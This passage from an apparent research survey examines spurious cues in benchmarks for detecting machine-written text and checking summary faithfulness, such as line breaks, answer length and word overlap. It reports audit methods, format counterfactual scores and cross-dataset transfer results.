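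The three arXiv subsets derive from the same data, so they represent one processing error that spread to two later releases rather than three independent cases. M4 has another defect, which is that it stores each of roughly 3,000 human abstracts five times, once for each generator. A random split puts copies of the same abstract in both the training and test data. Voznyuk and Grabovoy expected this to inflate scores, but when they kept all copies on one side of the split, the average macro-F1 across the ten subsets changed by only about 0.005.

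### Vocabulary and word length: bias or signal?

On GPABench2 and CHEAT, the formatting features are almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55. Word frequencies still separate the classes almost perfectly, and the probe scores 0.83 to 0.94, mainly because human and machine abstracts differ in average word length.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy accept such differences in style as legitimate evidence. There is good reason to treat them differently from line breaks, which may disappear when someone pastes a human-written abstract into a web form. Word length stays the same however people copy or convert the text.

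ChatGPT wrote all the machine abstracts in these three subsets, with only four prompt templates for GPABench2, so the difference in word length may be typical of ChatGPT under those prompts and absent from other models. Word frequencies worked less well on the arXiv subsets (0.88 to 0.92), which have between four and twelve generators. But the human texts differ too, so the number of generators may not be the reason.

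A cue is more plausible as a general sign of machine writing if it points the same way in several datasets. The averages that Pudasaini and colleagues report for three mixed-genre collections allow a rough check:

| Average per text | PAN CLEF, human / machine | COLING, human / machine | Ghostbuster, human / machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 64.3 / 43.3 | 78.2 / 72.1 | 82.1 / 69.8 |
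| Discourse markers | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 2.13 / 1.38 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

Reading ease, which falls as words and sentences get longer, is lower for machine text in all three collections, although the gap ranges from 21 points down to 6. Discourse markers are more common in human text in two collections and in machine text in the third. Whether human or machine text has the more varied vocabulary also depends on the collection. Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on features like these and found that the most influential ones differed markedly between PAN CLEF and COLING.

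Even a cue whose association with machine text stays the same can lead to errors on unusual texts. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found that detectors did well on complex texts but were particularly prone to misclassifying easy-to-read ones. A generator can also be told to write differently. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, study machine text that imitates a particular person's style and call the resulting problem a "feature-inversion trap".

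### Testing whether a detector uses the artefact

Like any partial-input baseline, the probe cannot show that a particular detector relies on the line breaks. Testing that requires changing only the formatting and checking whether the detector's decision changes.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy call such an edited text a format counterfactual. They first measured the line lengths and the rates of double spaces, curly quotes and dashes for each class in each subset. These measurements form a formatting profile, denoted θ_H for human texts and θ_M for machine texts. They then removed the formatting from each machine text x and applied one of the profiles. A program stripped everything but letters and digits from the original and edited texts and checked that the results matched exactly, to ensure that no word had changed.

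Let T be the machine texts that the detector originally classified correctly, and D its decision. The Artifact Reliance Score is the share of those decisions that the human profile reverses:

ARS = (1 / |T|) Σ_{x in T} 1[D(impose(x; θ_H)) = human]

Some detectors change their decisions after almost any edit. The machine profile therefore serves as a placebo, an edit of the same kind that does not make the text look more human. Subtracting its effect gives

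ARS_net = ARS − (1 / |T|) Σ_{x in T} 1[D(impose(x; θ_M)) = human]

This score has a selection problem. If a detector recognises few machine texts, those in T are probably the ones whose formatting looked most machine-like to begin with, so imposing the human profile changes them most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's main measure avoids this by using all the machine texts, M, and the detector's score s for the machine class instead of its decision. They subtract the average fall in the score under the placebo from the average fall under the human profile. The original score cancels out, which leaves

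Δ_net = (1 / |M|) Σ_{x in M} [s(impose(x; θ_M)) − s(impose(x; θ_H))]

This is the average gap between the scores of two versions of the same text, one with machine formatting and one with human formatting.

### Results for three public detectors

They applied the test to three detectors that anyone can download, none of them trained on these benchmarks. One was released with HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers. Another is OpenAI's detector for text from GPT-2, an early language model. The third, RADAR, was trained against a paraphrasing model that was trained to evade it. They used 500 machine-written texts from each subset.

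| Subset | HC3 detector, ARS_net / Δ_net | GPT-2 detector, ARS_net / Δ_net | RADAR, ARS_net / Δ_net |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval arXiv | 0.453 / 0.200 | 0.343 / 0.137 | 0.177 / −0.006 |
| M4 arXiv | 0.579 / 0.267 | 0.230 / 0.121 | 0.054 / −0.019 |
| COLING arXiv | 0.423 / 0.207 | 0.347 / 0.138 | 0.115 / 0.013 |
| IDMGSP | −0.339 / −0.171 | −0.005 / −0.005 | 0.035 / 0.046 |
| CHEAT | −0.016 / −0.010 | 0.004 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.001 |

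Re-wrapping the lines of a machine-written arXiv abstract reversed 42% to 58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions, beyond the effect of the placebo. The abstract of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's paper gives this share as 20% to 27%, but those figures are the drop in the average score. The percentages represent relatively few texts because the detector performed poorly even before the lines were re-wrapped. It recognised only 159 of the 500 machine-written abstracts from SemEval, and the human profile reversed about 72 of those decisions, or 14% of all 500. The GPT-2 detector relied less on formatting. RADAR's average score hardly moved, so its reversed decisions on the arXiv subsets probably result from the selection problem.

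IDMGSP helps test whether selection alone explains the results, because its artefact is reversed. In IDMGSP, 24% of the machine introductions contain newlines and none of the human ones do. If selection alone were responsible, the HC3 detector's score should still be positive. Instead, the machine profile, which adds newlines, reversed 41.8% of its correct decisions, and the human profile reversed 7.9%. On CHEAT, where the classes have the same formatting, the effect was close to zero.

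The detector may instead tend to label any visibly disturbed text as human, which would produce the same pattern on both the arXiv subsets and IDMGSP. On the arXiv subsets, the human profile is the heavier edit, adding a line break about every 76 characters, while the placebo adds only a few. On IDMGSP, the machine profile is the heavier edit. A placebo that disturbed the text as much in some other way, such as by inserting line breaks at random, would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, changing the layout is enough to get many machine abstracts past this detector.

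Voznyuk and Grabovoy found little effect in the other direction. When they imposed the machine profile on human texts that the detectors had classified correctly, at most 2% of the decisions changed. For these three detectors, the main risk from formatting is therefore missed machine text rather than false accusations against people whose text has lost its line breaks.

The probe predicted the results of this more laborious test well. Across the ten subsets, its macro-F1 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the HC3 detector's ARS_net. It did not predict how much performance a detector trained on one subset would lose on the others (a correlation of −0.16, indistinguishable from zero). The sample is only ten subsets, six of which are related.

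### What normalising the format changes

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also fine-tuned two encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on each subset and tested them on the other nine. The encoders have different tokenizers, which split a text into pieces before the network processes it. DeBERTa's tokenizer discards the newlines and repeated spaces that RoBERTa's keeps, so a wrapped abstract and its normalised version are the same input to DeBERTa.

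| Trained and tested on | Surface probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 arXiv | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval arXiv | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING arXiv | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa did as well as the probe or better, and DeBERTa scored about as well as the probe did on normalised text. A leaderboard for these subsets would therefore rank the two encoders largely by whether they can detect line breaks. This also qualifies the finding that Fast-DetectGPT beat a fine-tuned model, DeBERTa, on all ten subsets. RoBERTa would have beaten Fast-DetectGPT on the arXiv subsets, but by relying on line breaks.

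RoBERTa's advantage disappeared on other data. After training on any of the arXiv subsets, it gave every text in the four benchmarks from outside the M4 family the same label (macro-F1 0.333). That label was presumably "machine", since a detector that had learned to look for wrapped lines would find very few there. (Voznyuk and Grabovoy call all four benchmarks format-clean, but IDMGSP, with its reversed artefact, appears to be one of them.)

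Normalising the text before training raised the average on those four benchmarks from 0.333 to 0.652. The gain was 0.411 for training on COLING abstracts, 0.347 for SemEval and 0.197 for M4. But RoBERTa's average score on the arXiv subsets fell by 0.225, to about 0.77, which is a better estimate than the earlier score of how well it can recognise machine-written abstracts.

Averaged over all ten subsets, the benefit is much smaller:

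| RoBERTa, average macro-F1 | Same subset | Other subsets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
| Normalised text | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |

The generalisation gap, the difference between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data, shrank by a third. But 0.074 of that reduction came from a lower score on familiar data and only 0.030 from a higher score on unfamiliar data, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of what normalising achieved. Detectors trained on subsets without the artefact barely changed. The detector trained on CHEAT, for example, went from 0.958 to 0.964 when tested on the same subset. DeBERTa never saw the line breaks and, as expected, its averages also barely changed. Normalising thus removes one specific shortcut but does not make detectors more robust in general.

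Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried keeping the artefact in the data but giving less weight to the training examples that the probe classified easily. On the arXiv subsets, the probe's confidence was about 99% for almost every example, so nearly all of them got very little weight. On SemEval's abstracts, both encoders predicted only one class. The method helped slightly where the probe's confidence was lower. For RoBERTa trained on GPABench2's computer science abstracts, it raised the score on other subsets from 0.733 to 0.748.

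They recommend that anyone releasing such a dataset first convert the human texts to the format of the machine texts and publish the probe's score with the data.

### A smaller effect in RAID

An earlier estimate of how much formatting contributes, based on the RAID benchmark, was much lower. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID* from about 2,000 human documents in each of eight domains, including abstracts from arXiv, and the output of 11 generators prompted with the same titles. In a 2025 contest on this data, several detectors caught over 99% of machine texts while flagging 5% of human ones. The organisers, Dugan and colleagues, looked through the texts by hand and found that only the human abstracts had regular newlines and only the machine recipes had numbered steps. They removed the worst examples and trained RoBERTa on both versions of the data. Its score fell from 92.67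 with the original data to 89.67 with the cleaned data. They call the difference small but significant and leave open whether such cues explain the high scores in the contest.

The three-point drop on RAID is far smaller than the 22.5 points that RoBERTa lost on the arXiv subsets. Both groups used the same base model, so the tokenizer does not explain the difference. The two results are still compatible, because RAID's figure covers eight domains and the organisers' cleaning was partial, whereas normalising removes every line break. The organisers give no breakdown by domain. If the domains counted equally and the whole effect came from abstracts and recipes, the drop would be about 12 points in each. If it came from abstracts alone, the drop there would be 24 points.

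The contest results give some reason to suspect that the effect is concentrated in certain domains. Recipes and abstracts were the easiest to detect, with average detection rates of 78.5% and 74.6% across all entries. The organisers suggest that this is because both follow a formula, which may well be part of the reason. However, one team's RoBERTa detector caught 98.8% of machine recipes and 83.1% of machine abstracts, but only 40.5% of machine Reddit posts and less than 8% of the machine texts in each of the other five domains. A detector that had learned mainly from layout could produce such results.

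RAID also includes edited machine texts, which are close to format counterfactuals but have no placebo. OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector caught 55.7% of the unedited texts. Adding blank lines between half of the sentences barely changed the rate (55.1%), while adding extra spaces between words cut it to 40.1%. Switching the case of the first letter in 5% of the words cut it to 19.3%, so this detector may be sensitive to odd typography of any kind, rather than to double spaces in particular.

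## Audits of summary-faithfulness datasets

The usual partial-input baseline for a faithfulness dataset is a classifier given the summary but not the document. Its score depends heavily on where the unfaithful summaries came from.

### How the datasets are made

To save annotation time, many developers make false examples by altering true text. An early method, used for FactCC, did this with rules. According to *FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022), FactCC's training data begin with random sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles. Software makes true examples by translating a sentence into another language and back, which rewords it, and false ones by applying a rule such as swapping one name for another or adding a negation. The rules produce only a few kinds of error and can make sentences awkward.

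A language model can write more natural errors. The makers of DocNLI used one to replace words and sentences in news summaries, and added converted question-answering data. Utama and colleagues went further with their own dataset, Falsesum, and trained a generator to make the kinds of mistakes that summarisers make:

1. Software extracts the actions and participants from a CNN/DailyMail article and its true summary, and shuffles them into two lists.
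2. It blanks out some of them in the summary.
3. In training, the generator learns to restore the original summary, with the right pieces available in the lists.
4. To create a false summary, the software deletes the right pieces, and the generator fills the blanks with wrong ones from the article.

In a second mode, the right pieces are also missing during training, so the generator learns to invent details. One true summary was "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges," and its false version was "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." Utama and colleagues checked 200 false summaries by hand and found that 86% of those from the first mode and 81% of those from the second were unfaithful. False summaries make up half of the dataset, so about 8% of its labels would be wrong even if every true summary were faithful.

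Newer datasets use general-purpose models to create false examples. For *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote false versions in two ways and picked the more plausible one, producing 30,000 false examples across question answering, dialogue and summaries. *TrueBrief* (2026) replaces names in a true summary with related but false ones, then paraphrases parts of it. The benchmark *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) still makes all of its own false samples by altering true ones.

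When each false summary is paired with a true summary of the same document, the document's topic and outlet cannot predict the label. Any bias must lie in the summary itself or in its relation to the document. If people wrote the true summaries and a model wrote the false ones, a checker can succeed by detecting machine-written text. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) avoids this by using GPT-4.1-mini to write both the true and the false sentences. But only the prompt for false sentences requires a made-up factual detail, so those sentences may contain more specifics.

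The alternative is to collect real output and have people label it. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) combines nine test sets from six datasets of this kind. The errors occur naturally, so no generator or rule separates the classes, but some sources and systems produce many more errors than others. *HALT-RAG* (2025) cites earlier research in which over 70% of one-sentence XSum summaries had unsupported content, while Utama and colleagues cite about 30% for abstractive summarisers in general. Pooling sources with such different error rates makes the label correlate with the source.

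| Origin of the unfaithful text | Examples | Bias it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alter true sentences | FactCC | Awkward wording, few kinds of error |
| A language model rewrites true text | DocNLI, Falsesum, HaluEval | The model's word choice, extra length, implausible content |
| Real systems make errors and people label them | RAGTruth, the sets in SHAM-Bench | Error rates that differ by task, source and system |

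### Classifiers that see only the summary

Utama and colleagues measured the bias in three datasets by training classifiers on the summaries without the articles. They used RoBERTa and two simpler models without its pretraining: CBOW, which averages word vectors and ignores word order, and BiLSTM, which processes the words in order.

| Accuracy without the document, % | FactCC | DocNLI | Falsesum |
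|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 50.84 | 53.55 | 50.00 |
| CBOW | 60.36 | 70.38 | 56.13 |
| BiLSTM | 68.26 | 73.04 | 57.62 |
| RoBERTa | 82.15 | 78.46 | 69.38 |

RoBERTa covered 64% of the distance between the majority baseline and a perfect score on FactCC, 54% on DocNLI and 39% on Falsesum. On FactCC, accuracy rose steeply once the classifier had word order and pretraining, as one would expect if the rules used to generate examples leave ungrammatical or odd sentences. Much of the bias in DocNLI is in the choice of words, since averaged word vectors were enough to reach 70%.

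Some of this accuracy may come from general knowledge instead of traces in the wording. Even someone who had never seen the article would doubt that many children face fraud charges. Relying on general knowledge is still a shortcut for a faithfulness checker, because a checker that judges plausibility will accept a believable error and reject an accurate summary of a surprising event.

The summary-only score is a poor guide to how useful a dataset is for training. Utama and colleagues added 100,000 examples from each dataset to standard inference data and tested the resulting checkers on four human-labelled benchmarks, where guessing scores about 50. The average score was 74.2 with Falsesum, 69.0 with FactCC and 55.4 with DocNLI. DocNLI did worst even though its summaries reveal the label less often than FactCC's. Falsesum's lead may therefore come as much from its more realistic errors as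 from its weaker bias.

### Length and stock phrases

Language models tend to write long answers when asked for false ones. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, *Chainpoll* (2023) found that false answers averaged 66 characters and true ones 14. It also found that 90% of the true answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A rule that rejects every answer of 25 characters or more would be right about 92.5% of the time on balanced data. HaluEval's summaries seem harder to classify from their text alone. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a DeBERTa classifier trained on HaluEval lost far more F1 on summaries than on answers when it had no source text.

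The problem persists in recent data. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, and the false answers averaged 76.5 words against 35.0 for the faithful ones. Whether an answer contained a number was much less informative than its length, since 71.1% of the false answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones contained one.

The labelling method can also create a link between length and label. In question answering, researchers often label an answer false if its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, is below a threshold. A long correct answer shares only a small part of its words with a short reference, so this rule can label it false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced such labels with judgements of meaning by a language model. On one set of questions, the AUROC of a detector based on perplexity (how improbable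 a model's output is under that model) fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Measures of answer length alone rivalled much more complex detectors.

*ToolHACE* (2026) describes a cruder artefact, caught before release, in its dataset of responses from models that use software tools. In one class of error, 99.0% of the responses ended with a phrase beginning "Would you like". The researchers replaced the phrase and added similar endings to correct responses. Length still predicted two other classes, so they paired those examples with twins that keep the answer word for word but change the context to flip the label. A classifier that sees only the answer cannot do better than chance on such a pair. The same approach could work for summaries, by editing the document instead of the summary.

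### A text-similarity score of 0.98 on HaluEval

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, audited six corpora for detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements by a language model. They report that four of the six (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put both the correct and the false answer into the prompt. A detector that processes the prompt can then compare the two. To measure how far such a comparison goes, they used a simple text-similarity score:

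s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

Here r_hal is the false answer and r_ref is the correct reference answer. The tfidf function turns each answer into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when the answers share no words. The score uses only the two answers, not the question, the source document or a model's internal states. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

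This makes the score a useful control for detectors that are also given both answers. If comparing words is enough to score 0.98, a detector's score of 0.96 does not show that it can detect a model's uncertainty. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. That drop is stronger evidence than the similarity score, although the new answers may also contain subtler errors.

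The score cannot prove that a faithfulness checker has a shortcut, because a checker gets a document and one summary, with no reference summary to compare. The formula also gives one value for each pair of answers, so by itself it cannot rank a false answer against its true counterpart. The HaluEval sample had 500 open-domain answers and no summaries. For a classifier that sees one answer at a time, the difference in length that *Chainpoll* found is better evidence of bias.

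In the other two corpora, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the model writes its response freely and the label comes afterwards. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that all 22 detection methods they tested had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where human experts supplied the labels. Their results table has two exceptions, at 0.78 and 0.39, so "near chance" describes most of the methods but not all of them. On HaluBench, two supervised probes, DRIFT and the older SAPLMA, reached about 0.91. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. HaluBench is not free of textual cues either, because the similarity score reached 0.77 there. (A diagram in the paper puts it at about 0.50, and the tables also disagree on DRIFT's score on MedHallu, which is 0.55 in one and 0.89 in another.)

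Most of the 22 methods use the internal states of a language model, so their failure on RAGTruth is weak evidence about checkers that classify text. The result still matters for those checkers because a text classifier fine-tuned on answers written to be false can learn how such answers look, and naturally occurring errors may look different.

### Error rates in human-labelled data

RAGTruth has its own bias, which appears when researchers pool its three tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the tasks for responses by Llama-2 7B. In one of them, data-to-text, the model describes structured data in prose. ReDeEP is a detector that uses the model's internal states, and the logistic regression is a simple probe of the same states.

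| Task | Share with hallucinations | ReDeEP, AUROC | Logistic regression, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Question answering | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summaries | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Both detectors did better on the pooled data than on any single task. That can happen when a detector identifies the task and the tasks have different error rates. Dubanowska and colleagues confirmed that identifying the task is enough to score close to ReDeEP. They tested a rule that labels every data-to-text response as hallucinated and every other response as correct, regardless of its content, and its AUROC was 0.71.

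This is the source–label correlation that Tan and colleagues formalise, with the task as the source. A linear probe identified the data-to-text prompts from the model's internal states without error. These prompts contain JSON, so a fine-tuned text classifier could also identify them from their braces and quotation marks. Reporting scores for each task separately, as RAGTruth does, exposes the problem.

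The mix of tasks may also explain why Hussain and Kantarcioglu found scores so close to chance on the same dataset. They describe their sample of 500 as news and question answering. If it has no data-to-text responses, it lacks the most useful shortcut, and the scores should be closer to the 0.58 to 0.69 that Dubanowska and colleagues found on the other two tasks. They also used a different model, so the results are not directly comparable.

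A detector's score can also depend on which systems wrote the summaries. Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, trained detectors to name the type of error in summaries from four human-labelled datasets. A fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 47.5 on summaries from the oldest systems and 32.2 on those from systems published in or after 2020. Chan and colleagues conclude that older systems' errors are easier to recognise. However, F1 usually rises when errors are more common. In balanced accuracy, which is the average recall of the classes, BERT scored 65.1 on the oldest systems and 62.5 on the newest, and another detector did better on the newer systems. A high score on pooled data could therefore partly reflect the age of the summarisers, but age seems to have only a modest effect on how well detectors recognise errors.

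### Copying as a sign of faithfulness

A summary-only baseline cannot detect shortcuts that depend on both the article and the summary. The most important of these is word overlap. A sentence copied from an article is nearly always faithful to it, so a checker can do well by measuring how much of the summary is copied. Such a checker will reject faithful paraphrases and accept copied sentences in which a single changed word introduces an error.

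Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, used human faithfulness ratings of summaries that 16 systems generated from CNN/DailyMail articles. They measured copying by coverage, the share of the summary's words that also occur in the article, and density, the average length of the passages copied from it. They compared the scores of two trained checkers, FactCC and DAE, with density and with the human ratings.

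| Rank correlation with | Human ratings | Density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

A checker's scores should correlate somewhat with density, because copied summaries are more faithful. But density correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did. If that correlation is about 0.38, a checker that agreed perfectly with people would also have a correlation of only 0.38 with density, and FactCC and DAE are both far above that. By a rough calculation, they add little to what density already predicts, since with density held constant, the correlation with human ratings would be about 0.18 for FactCC and 0.15 for DAE.

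The consequences are clearest when a developer uses a checker to decide which of two summarisers is more faithful. Durmus and colleagues compared the checkers' choices with people's, first for all pairs of systems and then only for pairs of systems that were faithful (rated above 4.5 out of 5) and abstractive (density below 30).

| Agreement with people on the better system, % | All pairs | Faithful, abstractive systems |
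|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |

Within the second group, both checkers scored below the 50% expected from chance. These systems all copy little, so density no longer indicates which one is better. The group contains only a few of the 16 systems, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these were the systems developers most wanted to compare.

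Utama and colleagues found the same weakness in individual summaries. They divided FactCC's human-labelled test set into five parts by how much each summary copies from its source. In a part with a median overlap score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the checker trained on FactCC's synthetic data labelled nearly every summary faithful and scored close to the 50% that a majority vote would get. The checker trained on Falsesum did better in all five parts and had its largest lead in this one.

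### What later checkers do

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran a related test on six later checkers. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features, such as word overlap, and used its predictions to sort new summaries by difficulty. If the network made a fairly confident prediction, they rated the summary easy when the prediction was right and hard when it was wrong. They rated the rest medium.

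All six checkers did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval, which generates and answers questions, and SummaC-Conv, which uses an inference model, did much worse on the others. Three fine-tuned checkers (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) and a prompted GPT-4o-mini held up better on medium summaries but still did poorly on hard ones. This suggests that later checkers rely less on surface features than the weakest earlier ones, but the test probably overstates how much they still rely on them. If a person mislabelled a summary, the small network may predict the right label but be marked wrong, which places the summary in the hard group, where even a perfect checker would be marked wrong on it.

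Ramprasad and Wallace also obtained more direct evidence by appending random sentences from the source document to unfaithful summaries. The original error remained, but the score rose disproportionately for every checker except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, often by as much as when a person corrected the error. Part of this rise may come from a flaw in how the checkers combine sentences rather than from a shortcut learned from the data. AlignScore, for example, splits a summary into parts and aggregates the results, and an average goes up when one more part is faithful.

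Such averaging cannot fully explain their finding that the incomplete sentence "the document discusses" scored more than 0.2 points higher by itself than the original summaries did with SummaC-Conv and the three fine-tuned checkers. Appending a stock phrase to a summary raised the score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. In one hand-picked case, MiniCheck's score for a false claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. These phrases are unlike ordinary summaries, so the results mainly show that the scores are easy to manipulate.

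GPT-4o-mini barely reacted to the added phrases, but Ramprasad and Wallace found a different weakness when they tested it on ConflictBank, an existing dataset that pairs false claims with documents rewritten to support them. Given such a document, the model scored a true but unsupported statement above a false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered documents, it scored the unsupported statement higher in only 0.2% of cases. A prompted model avoids the biases of a fine-tuning set but can still judge a summary by its plausibility.

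### Position in news articles

News writers put the most important facts first, so most of the content in the New York Times and CNN/DailyMail reference summaries comes from the first half of the article. Li and colleagues report a similar share, 69%, for DUC, an older set of news summaries. If summaries drew evenly on the whole article, the share would be about 50%.

RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, and Utama and colleagues report that FactCC documents average 546 words, so an article of average length has to be cut short. Cutting off the end rarely removes the evidence for a news summary, which is usually near the beginning, so a checker trained only on news can learn that a claim without support there is false. The same checker would reject a faithful summary of a scientific paper whose main result appears near the end.

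Second, the position of content in the article may itself be a cue to the label, regardless of input length. Falsesum's true summaries draw mostly on the beginning of the article, but its generator fills the blanks with material from anywhere in it, so content from late in the article may be more common in the false summaries. FactCC's synthetic data should have less of this bias, because both classes start from random sentences.

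Both effects are predictions based on how the data were built. A simple test would be to move the sentence that supports a summary from the beginning of a document to the end, keep the total length within the checker's limit, and see whether the score falls.

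## Cross-dataset tests of machine-text detectors

An audit can find a bias in a dataset, but measuring how much performance a detector loses by relying on that bias requires other data. In a cross-dataset test, researchers fine-tune a detector on one dataset and run it unchanged on several others. They usually repeat this for each dataset and arrange the scores in a table, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores.

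Each row shows one detector's scores on different texts, and each column shows several detectors' scores on the same texts. If scores are high throughout a column, the machine texts in that dataset are probably easy to recognise, so a good score there is weak evidence about the training data. The most useful comparison is usually within a column, between the detector on the diagonal and one trained on another dataset. The difference between their scores is the target drop, which allows for how hard the test set is.

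A detector's performance can drop on a new dataset for many reasons. Published datasets tend to differ in topic, generator, prompts, share of machine text and formatting all at once, and sometimes in how they define machine-written text. A transfer table shows the combined effect of these differences, so separating them takes experiments that hold some of them fixed.

### DAGPap22 and SynSciPass

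Rosati fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa on DAGPap22, a contest dataset of scientific excerpts, and on SynSciPass. The machine-written passages in SynSciPass come from free-form generators such as GPT-2 and BLOOM, from paraphrasing tools and from translation software. The third test set pairs 1,000 English passages from SciELO, a collection of bilingual scientific texts, with Google's English translations of the Spanish versions. These translations count as machine-written. The last row of the table shows the score for labelling everything machine-written.

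| F1 | DAGPap22 | SynSciPass | SciELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on DAGPap22 | 99.6 | 31.4 | 52.0 |
| Trained on SynSciPass | 81.3 | 98.6 | 65.6 |
| Everything labelled machine | 81.3 | 17.3 | 66.7 |

The values in the last row vary so much because the datasets have different class balances. SynSciPass is 90.5% human text, while the DAGPap22 training set is mostly machine text, with 1,686 human and 3,664 machine excerpts (Glazkova and Glazkov, 2022, *Detecting Generated Scientific Papers using an Ensemble of Transformer Models*). The figure of 81.3 is based on the assumption that the DAGPap22 test set has the same balance as its training set.

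The detector trained on SynSciPass scores 81.3 on DAGPap22, the same as flagging every excerpt, though Rosati calls this score "quite good". The detector trained on DAGPap22 scores only 31.4 on SynSciPass, but that is higher than the score for flagging every excerpt there. The gap between the two detectors' scores therefore doesn't show that SynSciPass is the better training set.

Class balance also exaggerates the fall from 99.6 to 31.4. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. Its F1 would be about 93 with DAGPap22's balance but 63 with that of SynSciPass, which has so many more human texts that the detector would raise about as many false alarms as correct detections. But the DAGPap22 detector must also have made far more errors on the new passages, because a detector with a precision and recall of 99.6 on DAGPap22 would still score about 96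 on SynSciPass if its error rates stayed the same. An F1 of 31.4 could mean that it caught 90% of machine passages and flagged 40% of human ones, or that it caught half and flagged 18%.

Repeated sentences may give detectors a crude shortcut on DAGPap22. Glazkova and Glazkov, who came third in the contest with an F1 of 99.24, print four of the dataset's machine-written excerpts, and three of them repeat their opening sentence word for word. If many other excerpts do the same, a detector could score well by looking for repetition, but this would not help it with a fluent translation. Four examples are too few to show how common the pattern is, and Rosati did not know how the organisers had compiled the dataset.

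On the SciELO passages, the DAGPap22 detector flagged 54.6% of the translations and about 55% of the human passages (calculated from its precision). Rosati reports that training on SynSciPass raised F1 by more than 13 points, but the detector trained on all of SynSciPass flagged 94.5% of the translations and about 94% of the human passages. Two variants reached an F1 of 66.5 by flagging about 99% of both. Accuracy was close to 50% for every detector, so the higher F1 came from flagging more texts, not from distinguishing translations from human passages. One variant, trained only on translations, did somewhat better when Rosati excluded the passages that the detectors classified with the least confidence.

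This test is severe because a translation keeps the author's content and argument and changes only the wording. Rosati considers it realistic, since researchers use translation software and a publisher's detector might flag their manuscripts.

Rosati also varied the generators in the training data while changing little else. When the training data included every generator, the detector had an F1 of 96.3 on BLOOM's passages. This fell to 28.0 when Rosati removed BLOOM, while scores for the other generators hardly changed. Removing a version of GPT-2 adapted to arXiv papers left that version's score at 97.9, presumably because other versions of GPT-2 remained.

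### Transfer among four benchmarks

Newer datasets and a well-trained detector do not remove the problem. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks:

- IntelLabs has peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences and machine reviews by five models, three of which are in the training data.
- MAGE has 437,000 texts from ten domains and 27 generators.
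- FAID has student theses and paper abstracts, including a third class of texts that people and models wrote together.
- MIRAGE has a large test set from five domains and 17 generators, but only 500 training pairs, each with a human text and a machine text from GPT-3.5 set to polish existing writing.

RoBERTa matched or beat the specialised detectors published with these benchmarks, so the losses below are not due to a weak detector. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of machine texts detected at the threshold that flags 1% of the human texts in the test set.

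| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.605 / 11.3% | 0.725 / 19.7% | 0.459 / 1.1% | 0.511 / 2.9% |

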